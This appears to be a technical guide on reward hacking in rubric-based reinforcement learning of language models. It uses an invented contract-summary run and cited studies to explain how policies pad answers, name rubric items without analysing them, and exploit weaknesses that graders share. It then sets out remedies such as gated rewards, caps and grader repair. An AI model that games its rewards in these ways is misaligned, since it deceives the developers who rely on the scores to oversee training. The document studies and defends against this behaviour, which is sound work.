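Every component score can rise while the responses get worse, so agreement among the scores doesn't prove that training is going well. This can happen when no component measures the quality that is declining, or when several graders share a weakness.

Suppose accuracy in the invented contract run is the share of a summary's statements that are true. If accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.70 while the summaries grew from 20 statements to 40, each summary would contain 12 false statements instead of 7. Accuracy, coverage and format could all go up while the client had more errors to find.

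### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found a loss of this kind in their medical run with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, where the exploitation rate had stayed fairly low. They had their panel of three frontier models compare the final trained model with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

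In the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. (Some changes in this table and the next differ slightly from a subtraction because of rounding.)

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
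| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and it is the quality the rubric rewards most directly. The three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes, so one model's preferences don't explain them. But the prompt pushed the judges towards this result by telling them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Most patients would probably agree with that rule, but the 78.4% doesn't show what the judges would prefer without it.

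A stronger grader made the fall in the overall rating smaller but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and by about 1 point under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Even if the strong grader were right about every criterion, the rubric would still reward worse answers. In that case, the policy exploits the rubric as a whole, because the rubric score is supposed to measure response quality.

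### A light component can fall unnoticed

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric criteria by what they reward. Most reward the presence of something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. A few penalise faults, such as false statements or content the response should leave out.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model | Change in points |
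|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, all | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Presence, safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Faults, all | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |
| Faults, incorrect statements only | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Faults, unwanted content only | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

The total rubric score rose by 13.5 points. The fault criteria lowered it by only $0.086 \times 2.0 \approx 0.17$ points. If the trained model had failed every fault criterion, the total would still have risen by about 9 points.

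A developer who plotted the fault criteria separately might still dismiss the fall of 2.0 points as noise, and could be right. If all criteria had roughly equal weights, this group would contain about 1,100 of them, and the standard error of the change would be about 2 points. The fall of 6.3 points on unwanted content is more than two standard errors, but averaging over both kinds of fault hides it.

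The trained model met slightly more of the criteria about incorrect statements, even though the panel's rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85. One possible reason is that these criteria are pass or fail, so a response with five false claims can get the same result as a response with one.

Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt from different checkpoints. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come mostly from the extra text. An accuracy score based on the share of true statements would miss them, as in the invented example with 12 false statements.

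### Missing penalties, or the way the criteria add up?

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Presence scores, length and errors rose together, but the researchers didn't train another policy on a rubric with more penalties to see whether quality held up.

They repeated the analysis on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They suggest that the smaller effects fit HealthBench's better balance, with 22.5% of the weight on faults. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings hadn't seen them. A more likely reason is that responses to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8.

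*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more direct test of the cause. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training, which ask whether the response makes the right decision for this user and states it clearly. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both, so a difference between judges can't explain a gap between the two scores.

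The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time. All the trained policies in the table used the same criteria, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
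| Groups of criteria that pay only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing how the criteria combine helped more than shortening responses or changing the weights, which barely helped. The researchers conclude that the weighted sum is the main problem, because a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. The invented contract run has the same flaw if each contract has ten equally weighted clauses. A summary that drops the termination clause and adds two trivial ones gains $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, even if the coverage grader is right about all three.

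This explanation is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues', though the paper presents it as an alternative. The best reward in the table recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%. Missing penalties could account for much of the rest, because no training criterion penalised burying an urgent referral under other advice.

The loss also depends on the task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

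### Graders that share a weakness

Correlated component scores make proxy points harder to find, but correlated grader errors are a bigger problem because they can make a decline look like progress. Suppose, in another version of the invented run, language models grade accuracy and coverage, and both graders give higher scores to long, confident summaries. The summaries become longer and more confident, which adds 0.10 to each score.

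| Invented variant | Before | After, as graded | After, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.5) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Coverage (0.3) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Format (0.2) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Total | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.721 |

No component falls, and the two graders seem to confirm each other. A third model that also likes confident length would agree with them.

Comparing the judges with one another can't reveal this error. Let two judges score the same quality $q$, with a shared error $c$ and separate errors $u_1$ and $u_2$:

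$$g_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad g_2 = q + c + u_2$$

The difference between their scores is $u_1 - u_2$, which doesn't contain $c$. Averaging reduces the separate errors but not $c$, so a policy that increases $c$ raises the average without making the judges disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point in a more general theory.

#### What ensembles of reward models achieved

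In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger model as the gold standard. One of their rules gave each response the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a penalty when the scores disagreed. These rules practically eliminated overoptimization when the reward models were used only to pick the best of many responses. When the policy was trained with PPO, the rules also needed a small KL penalty to do this.

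Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model gives the exploit a low score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles with human preference data and found errors that every member shared. With an ensemble trained to reward helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

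Using more diverse reward models did help. In a test where reward models chose the best of many summaries, the summaries chosen by five models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's in 90.0% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% on average for single models. But Eisenstein and colleagues explain that all the reward models may make the same mistake on text unlike the preference data.

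The problem persists with newer models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on the combined judgement of several models, and its reward kept rising while its true accuracy on GSM8K fell. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained against a reasoning judge could learn to produce outputs that also scored highly with a stronger reference judge and a benchmark's judge, even though the quality of the outputs didn't match their scores.

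#### How many independent judges a panel is worth

If $n$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

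Using judges from different families still helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.34, a panel of three is worth about 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges could never raise that above $1/0.34 \approx 2.9$.

These figures come from fixed sets of examples. A policy trained against a judge may learn to exploit errors that other judges share but that are rare in those sets, so a panel may help less on the policy's outputs.

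### Does training always sacrifice what it doesn't measure?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that some distortion is inevitable. They adapt a model from economics in which workers neglect tasks their employer can't measure.

In the adapted model, a response has $N$ qualities, but the reward measures only $K$ of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Let $w_i$ be how much the developer values quality $i$, and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The policy behaves as if quality $i$ had the weight

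$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the reward measures it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives the policy's behaviour. Relative to their true value, the unmeasured qualities have the lowest effective weights. Effort therefore shifts away from them, and the result is worse than the ideal allocation.

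For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward measures only the first. With $w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is highest when effort is proportional to the square of each weight, which gives a split of 80% to 20%. For a total effort of 1, the two qualities then add up to 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

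The theorem compares the trained policy with an ideal one, not with the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model in this example split a budget of 1 evenly, and training made effort three times as productive. The unmeasured quality would rise from $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ to $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$, even though it received too small a share of the effort. So the theorem doesn't imply that unmeasured qualities will fall, and the improvement in writing isn't evidence against it.

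The fixed budget also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' run poorly. In the theorem's model, effort on one quality can hurt another only by using up the budget. The policy in that run wrote nearly three times as much, which directly made it less concise. Wang and Huang discuss the opposite case, where work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, and accept that this weakens the effect.

The claim that distortion is inevitable also requires the ideal policy to put some effort into every quality. Suppose each quality equals $\ln(1+e)$ at effort $e$, the effort budget is 1, and the developer values the measured quality ten times as much as the other. The ideal policy and the trained one both put all their effort into the measured quality, so there is no distortion.

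Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the judge. But the medical experiments compared two single-number rewards, and the overall score for the list did much better than the weighted sum, so what a score responds to must matter as well as how many numbers it contains.

The paper leaves experimental tests to future work, so its argument is best used as a reason to look for neglected qualities. A developer can start by listing the qualities readers need in a response and marking any that no component scores. For the contract summaries, the list might include brevity, the order of the clauses and the number of false statements.

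### Checks to run when the curves agree

One check is to have a judge compare whole responses without seeing the rubric. In the invented run, the judge would see a contract and its unlabelled summaries from steps 200 and 300, and choose the summary that would serve the client better. Each pair needs judging in both orders, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. A preference for the earlier summary on 120 of 200 contracts would be 2.8 standard errors from an even split. It is also worth comparing against the untrained model, because the damage can start early. In one set of medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

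The choice of judge can reverse the result. In the same paper's science experiments, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. People should therefore read a sample of the responses, even when the judges agree. A second judge prompt that doesn't mention length or errors would show how much the instructions affect the verdict.

Developers should keep a few measures out of the reward and choose them before training starts. The best candidates are the qualities on the developer's list that no component scores. For contract summaries, they could include the number of false statements per summary, the word count and whether the most important clause comes first. Simple counts help because they don't depend on a model's grading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same principle by measuring reward hacking as the gap between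 the training reward and a quality signal that is independent of both the judge and the rubric.

To find exploitation that leaves the components in agreement, it helps to group the criteria by what they reward and plot each group separately. A good first split is between criteria that check whether something is present and criteria that check for faults, and the second group can then be split by type of fault. Each group needs enough criteria to reveal a fall in its score. With pass-or-fail criteria and separate samples, detecting a fall of five percentage points at two standard errors takes about 800 criteria per group at each checkpoint. Paired scores usually require fewer.

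The developer can also stress-test the whole reward before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a rubric item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1.

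## Choose a response once the cause is known

In the invented contract run, the panel rejected about 65% of the new coverage credits, so exploitation is the main problem. Scores in other runs will diverge for other reasons, and the wrong remedy can waste a run.

| Cause | What points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The fall is smaller than about two standard errors, or vanishes on new prompts | Evaluate more prompts, and more seeds if the budget allows, before changing the reward |
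| Neglect | An independent judge confirms the gain, and another policy achieves it without the loss | Normalise the components separately, or gate the easy component |
| Trade-off | The judge confirms the gain, and several different methods all suffer about the same loss | Ask the system's owner what exchange is acceptable, and set the weights to match |
| Exploitation | The judge rejects much of the gain | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the grader |
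| A quality that no component scores | The components agree, but a judge who compares whole responses prefers the earlier ones | Add a component for that quality, or change how the criteria combine |

When component scores diverge for several reasons in one run, it makes sense to repair the grader first, because the tests for neglect and for a trade-off rely on its scores. The owner's decision comes last because, until the other causes are fixed, the policies they would choose between may have false scores, or a better-trained policy may dominate them.

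### Go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the grader

The judge's scores should determine which checkpoint to keep. With the panel's coverage figures, the invented run totals 0.731 at step 200 and 0.686 at step 300, so the step 200 checkpoint is better. But it may not be the best place to restart, because the panel already rejected 50 of the 750 coverage credits there. If step 100 has almost no such credits, restarting from it takes another 100 steps of training but leaves less for the policy to unlearn.

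Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe a grader design that would suit the repair. They train models to answer questions about images and grade each response against a list of criteria for that question. If a program can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and the program compares it with the reference value. The extractor never sees the reference value, so it can't copy it. A language-model judge scores the remaining criteria using a written reference. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because a model that saw it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave one.

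For a contract summary, the extractor would get the summary and a question such as "What is the notice period?", and a program would compare the extractor's answer with the period in the contract. If the summary mentions the notice clause but doesn't state the period, the extractor won't find the answer there.

Yu and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones, 250 of each kind in the table. The last four columns give the false-positive rate, or how often the grader gave undeserved credit.

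| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Can see the reference values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four graders are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested a repair only on those would see no benefit. The differences on bad responses are small for samples of this size, but every change to the design raised the false-positive rate on every kind of response. Even the full design gave undeserved credit to 18% of the responses written to fool it, so a repaired grader still needs monitoring.

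### Why a lower weight only slows exploitation

Lowering the weight on coverage is quicker than repairing its grader, but the exploit still raises the total reward whenever its weighted gain exceeds its weighted loss. The padded summary from the earlier example gains 0.30 on coverage and loses 0.15 on accuracy, so padding raises its total reward if coverage has a weight above 0.25. A weight of 0.2 would discourage this padding, but the policy could pad with vague, true statements instead. These don't lower the accuracy score, so they raise the total reward at any coverage weight above zero.

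Group normalisation can also cancel the effect of lowering a component's weight. If a group has two summaries with the same accuracy and format scores, but one gains 0.20 on coverage by padding, the padded summary's total reward is 0.06 higher at a coverage weight of 0.3 and 0.006 higher at a weight of 0.03. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the padded summary's advantage is 0.707 in both cases.

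When accuracy also varies within the group, a lower weight on coverage helps. With the earlier invented spreads (0.30 for coverage and 0.10 for accuracy, independent of each other), cutting that weight from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the correlation between coverage and the advantage from 0.87 to 0.51. Training still reinforces padding, but more slowly.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested this on maths problems. One component rewarded correct answers, and a deliberately faulty one rewarded any negative answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 0.5 down to 0.1 on the faulty component. Lower weights delayed the exploit, but in every run nearly all the answers ended up negative. Accuracy on held-out problems fell to 0.02–0.03, compared with 0.31 when only correctness was rewarded.

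On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 worked, and only 4% of answers were negative at the end of training. But when the second component rewarded short answers instead, the same weight on the same model led to a collapse, so a weight that is safe in one run may fail in another. A weight of zero would remove the incentive, but the model would then receive no reward for coverage.

### Pay the easy component only when the hard one succeeds

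Neglect calls for a different remedy. Separate normalisation is the smaller change, and a gated reward is the stronger one. In a gated reward, one component pays only if another passes a threshold. With accuracy $a$, coverage $c$, format $f$ and a threshold $t$, the gated reward for the contract run would be

$$R = 0.5a + g(a)\,(0.3c + 0.2f), \qquad g(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

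Here are two invented responses, where accuracy is simply right or wrong:

| Invented response | Accuracy | Coverage | Format | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gate matters even though the plain sum already ranks the correct response higher, because the policy can choose only how to attempt the task, not whether the result is correct. Suppose a careful attempt is correct 40% of the time, with coverage of 0.4, while a careless one is correct 10% of the time, with full coverage. Both have full format scores. The plain sum averages 0.52 for the careful attempt and 0.55 for the careless one, so it favours carelessness. The gated reward averages 0.33 for the careful attempt and 0.10 for the careless one.

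Liu and colleagues compared a gate with lower reward weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They explain that the weights must differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

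They then restored equal weights and gave the length reward only for correct answers. The averages in the table, calculated from the paper's results, cover AIME and the four other maths tests.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
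| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Under GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points and average accuracy by 1.4. Under GRPO, it raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points, but small losses on three other tests cancelled the gain. The gate therefore worked better with separate normalisation than without it. The AIME figures are uncertain, since 4.6 points is between one and two problems out of 30.

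Under both methods, more answers went over the limit with the gate. This is partly intended, because the gate lets the policy use more tokens where correctness requires them. But the gate also removes any reward for keeping a wrong answer short, so some of the additional over-limit answers are probably failed attempts.

The gate also made the weights more useful. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of over-length answers rose steadily. Developers should therefore add the gate before using the weights to fine-tune the balance.

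Some easy components don't need a gate because learning them is a step towards the hard one. For example, a program has to run before it can pass any tests. In their coding runs, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward but added an ungated reward for programs that run without errors. Across four tests, adding the second reward cut the average share of programs with errors by about 7 points under both GRPO and GDPO. The average pass rate rose by 1 point under GRPO and fell by 1.4 points under GDPO.

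### What a gate costs

A gate makes the reward sparser. If every response in a group fails the gate, none gets any reward for coverage or format. With eight rollouts per prompt and pass-or-fail accuracy, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the success rate. This almost never happens at the invented run's starting accuracy of 0.60, but it happens for 43% of groups at a success rate of 0.10 and for 85% at 0.02. Verma warns that a gate can't shape behaviour that never passes it. For very hard tasks, the book recommends supervised training first, partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

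The gate also increases the reward gained by fooling the grader that controls it. Suppose the wrong response in the example above fools the accuracy grader. Its plain sum would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, but its gated reward would rise from 0 to 1.00. Because the gate doubles the gain from this exploit, the accuracy grader needs an independent test before the gate is added.

A gate also doesn't fix the grader whose score it controls. Among accurate summaries, one padded with clause names would still score higher on coverage than one without the padding. Gating helps against an exploit only to the extent that the exploit makes a response fail the gate.

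### A gate that opens gradually

A hard threshold treats an answer that just misses it like a hopeless one. Verma's search agent uses a smoother gate based on its F1 score:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times \text{behaviour}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here "behaviour" is the grounding score minus the three penalties. The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, then 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1.

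The benefit of a smooth gate must come from the partial credit it gives. Verma argues that the gate keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward. The exact curve probably matters little, because $\sigma(F_1)$ only ranges from 0.50 to 0.73 as $F_1$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the behaviour terms by $F_1$ alone would do nearly the same thing.

The gate also removes the penalties for wrong answers, along with the rewards. An agent that makes twenty useless searches and then answers wrongly gets no penalty for the searches. A developer could discourage this by leaving the search penalty outside the gate, but then the policy could again gain by searching too little.

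The evidence for this gate is mixed. Verma reports that it stopped the exploitation seen under the plain sum. But in a later comparison of four variants, a constant gate did worst, below even the plain sum, so adding a gate doesn't guarantee improvement. The final design also relied on a method for controlling the policy's randomness, and accuracy on questions that need several searches got worse without it. Tests that removed individual behaviour terms were unfinished. The test without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, and Verma paused the one without the tool-call penalty at about step 250.

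### Essential criteria as a gate

A gate can also work inside a single component. Yu and colleagues label each criterion as essential or additional. A response gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or below 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum of its scores on all the criteria. For the contract summaries, covering the termination clause could be an essential criterion, so a summary that left it out couldn't compensate by covering two trivial clauses.

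Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group so that small differences count. This can make the gate very strict. Suppose all the responses pass two essential criteria, with scores from 0.92 to 0.98 on each. After stretching, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and only the highest becomes 1. A response with 0.95 on both would then get no reward. Pass-or-fail criteria avoid this problem.

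The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared their method with a reward based only on checkable final answers. The untrained model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Final-answer reward | Rubric with essential criteria |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubric did better on all three datasets, but the two methods differ in their criteria, their graders and how they combine scores, so the comparison can't show how much the gate contributed. The researchers also reported each method's checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all six trained scores are probably a little high.

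### Choose which component to trust

Li and colleagues call their gate Trust-Anchored Gating. One component is the anchor, and the others pay only to the extent that the anchor is satisfied. With an anchor $r_1$, one other component $r_2$ and a constant $\lambda$, the reward is

$$R = r_1\,\frac{1 + \lambda r_2}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, as in their experiments, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer that doesn't satisfy the second component scores 0.5, and a correct answer that does scores 1.

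The table gives results for the maths problems, where the second component rewarded either answers under 200 tokens or negative answers. Each score is the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | 1.7B model, short answers | 4B model, short answers | 1.7B model, negative answers | 4B model, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
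| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Anchored gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights, the reward for short answers led both models to write about nine tokens, too few for much more than a guess. The gate kept most of the accuracy, and responses were 33% shorter than with correctness-only training on the smaller model and 44% shorter on the larger one. A Lagrangian method adapted from constrained RLHF collapsed in all four settings. On programming problems with a reward for fast code, the 4B model solved 59.5% with the gate, 59.3% with correctness alone and 35.0% with equal weights.

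Separate normalisation also failed here, although it had helped in Liu and colleagues' maths runs. The length limits may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for long reasoning. In Li and colleagues' experiment, untrained responses averaged almost 500 tokens, and fewer than 1% were both correct and under the 200-token limit. When success on both components is that rare, the stronger remedy seems justified despite its drawbacks.

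Taking the lower of the two scores resembles a gate, but it gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long, so nothing reinforces long correct solutions while the policy learns to shorten them. A useful gate has to reward the hard component even when the other score is low.

Li and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified setting with two pass-or-fail components. One behaviour always satisfies the easy component, and another satisfies the hard one only some of the time. If the reward treats the components alike and gives credit for either one alone, the average GRPO update eventually leads to the easy behaviour from any starting point. With the gate, it leads to the hard behaviour. But in one of their examples, where 80% of attempts satisfy both components, the easy behaviour needs about a million updates to take over, far more than an ordinary run includes.

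To choose the anchor automatically, the method trains the policy on each component alone for 300 steps and picks the one that causes the least drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. This relies on the assumption that an exploit usually takes the policy far from its normal behaviour. In the maths runs, the other component caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the method chose correctness every time.

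A developer who already knows which component matters most doesn't need this step. Low drift could also mean that a component is too hard for the policy to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a match with what people want. Their anchors were also unusually reliable because they used reference answers and unit tests. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the policy can fool the anchor, which is the main risk if a language model grades accuracy.

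### Write the gate in a hosted formula

OpenAI's *Graders*, the reference page for the multi-grader format, lists what a `calculate_output` formula can contain. The operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and the functions are `min`, `max`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil`, `exp`, `sqrt` and `log`. There are no comparisons or `if` statements, so the gate has to use arithmetic. If accuracy is always 0 or 1, multiplication is enough:

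```json
"calculate_output": "accuracy * (0.5 + 0.3 * coverage + 0.2 * format)"
```

This gives 0.82 and 0 for the two invented responses. If accuracy can take values in between, `floor` can act as the threshold:

```json
"calculate_output": "0.5 * accuracy + floor(accuracy + 0.25) * (0.3 * coverage + 0.2 * format)"
```

The `floor` term is 1 when accuracy is at least 0.75 and 0 otherwise. For a different threshold $t$, the number to add is $1 - t$. A threshold between two possible scores is safest, because rounding errors can push a score exactly on the threshold to the wrong side. This method also requires accuracy to stay between 0 and 1, which is the default range for OpenAI's model graders.

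A Python grader could use an `if` statement, but it has no network access, so it can't call a language model to score accuracy. It also returns a single number, which would hide the component scores. OpenAI lets users run a grader on a sample response before training, and the two invented responses make a good first test. OpenAI is retiring these graders along with its fine-tuning service, but the same arithmetic works in any reward code. Customers can use an `if` statement instead on services where they write the reward function.

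### Cap a component at its estimated limit

If a component is reliable up to a certain score, capping it there can stop higher scores from increasing the reward. With a cap of 0.75, the coverage term in the invented run becomes `0.3 * min(coverage, 0.75)`. Raising a summary's coverage from 0.75 to 0.92 then adds nothing to its reward, so any loss of accuracy along the way lowers its total.

Capping each response's score at 0.75 is different from limiting the average to 0.75. If half the summaries score 0.50 and half score 1.00, the average is 0.75 before the cap but only 0.625 after it, so the policy still has an incentive to improve the weaker summaries, which is usually desirable. As with μ-PPO, nothing pushes the uncapped average back down if it rises above 0.75.

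A cap's limit is an estimate, and in the constrained RLHF experiments a 10% error in the thresholds was enough to worsen results. A cap also doesn't affect exploitation below the limit, so the policy could still reach 0.75 by listing clause names if that were easier than explaining them. A cap therefore suits a component that is sound up to its limit, and it can serve as a stopgap while someone repairs a faulty grader.

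### When the owner has to decide

If the graders are sound and no method avoids the loss, the owner has to say which trade-off is acceptable. The developer can then choose one of the policies already trained or set new weights and train again.

A gate also gives one component strict priority over the others. With a threshold of 0.75 on accuracy, a summary at 0.74 earns nothing for coverage, however complete it is. That suits an owner who would reject such a summary anyway, but weights are better for an owner who would accept slightly lower accuracy in return for much broader coverage. Li and colleagues assume that one component matters most and leave the case of several equally important ones to future work.

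The developer should record the owner's decision, including the exchange rate between component scores and any minimum scores. Otherwise, someone who sees accuracy fall in a later run may mistake an accepted trade-off for a fault.

### Check that the exploitation has not moved

The developer can first check the repaired coverage grader without any training, by running it on the saved summaries from steps 200 and 300. Its scores should now be close to the panel's figures of 0.70 and 0.66, and it should pass the stress tests that the old grader failed. Even if it does, repairing one grader can make another the easiest to exploit.

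The next check is a new run from the chosen checkpoint, with an independent judge scoring every component. Here are invented results at step 300:

| Component | Original run, grader | Original run, judge | Repaired run, grader | Repaired run, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Coverage | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Format | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The repair worked for coverage, where the gap between grader and judge shrank from 0.26 to 0.02. But the accuracy gap grew from 0.01 to 0.12, which suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the accuracy grader. A developer who checked only coverage would have missed this. The judge still scores the new policy higher than the old one on both components, so the repair was worthwhile even though the accuracy grader now needs attention.

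This check should use a different judge from the one that guided the repair. If the developer adjusted the coverage grader until it agreed with the panel, the grader may now share the panel's mistakes. A different model, new contracts and some human ratings give a fairer test. OpenAI likewise recommends comparing model grades with those of human experts.

Exploitation can also move to a quality that no component scores, so it is worth repeating both the simple counts and the comparison of whole summaries. A hundred clean steps after a repair are not much reassurance, because exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in Wang and colleagues' runs with deliberately faulty graders.
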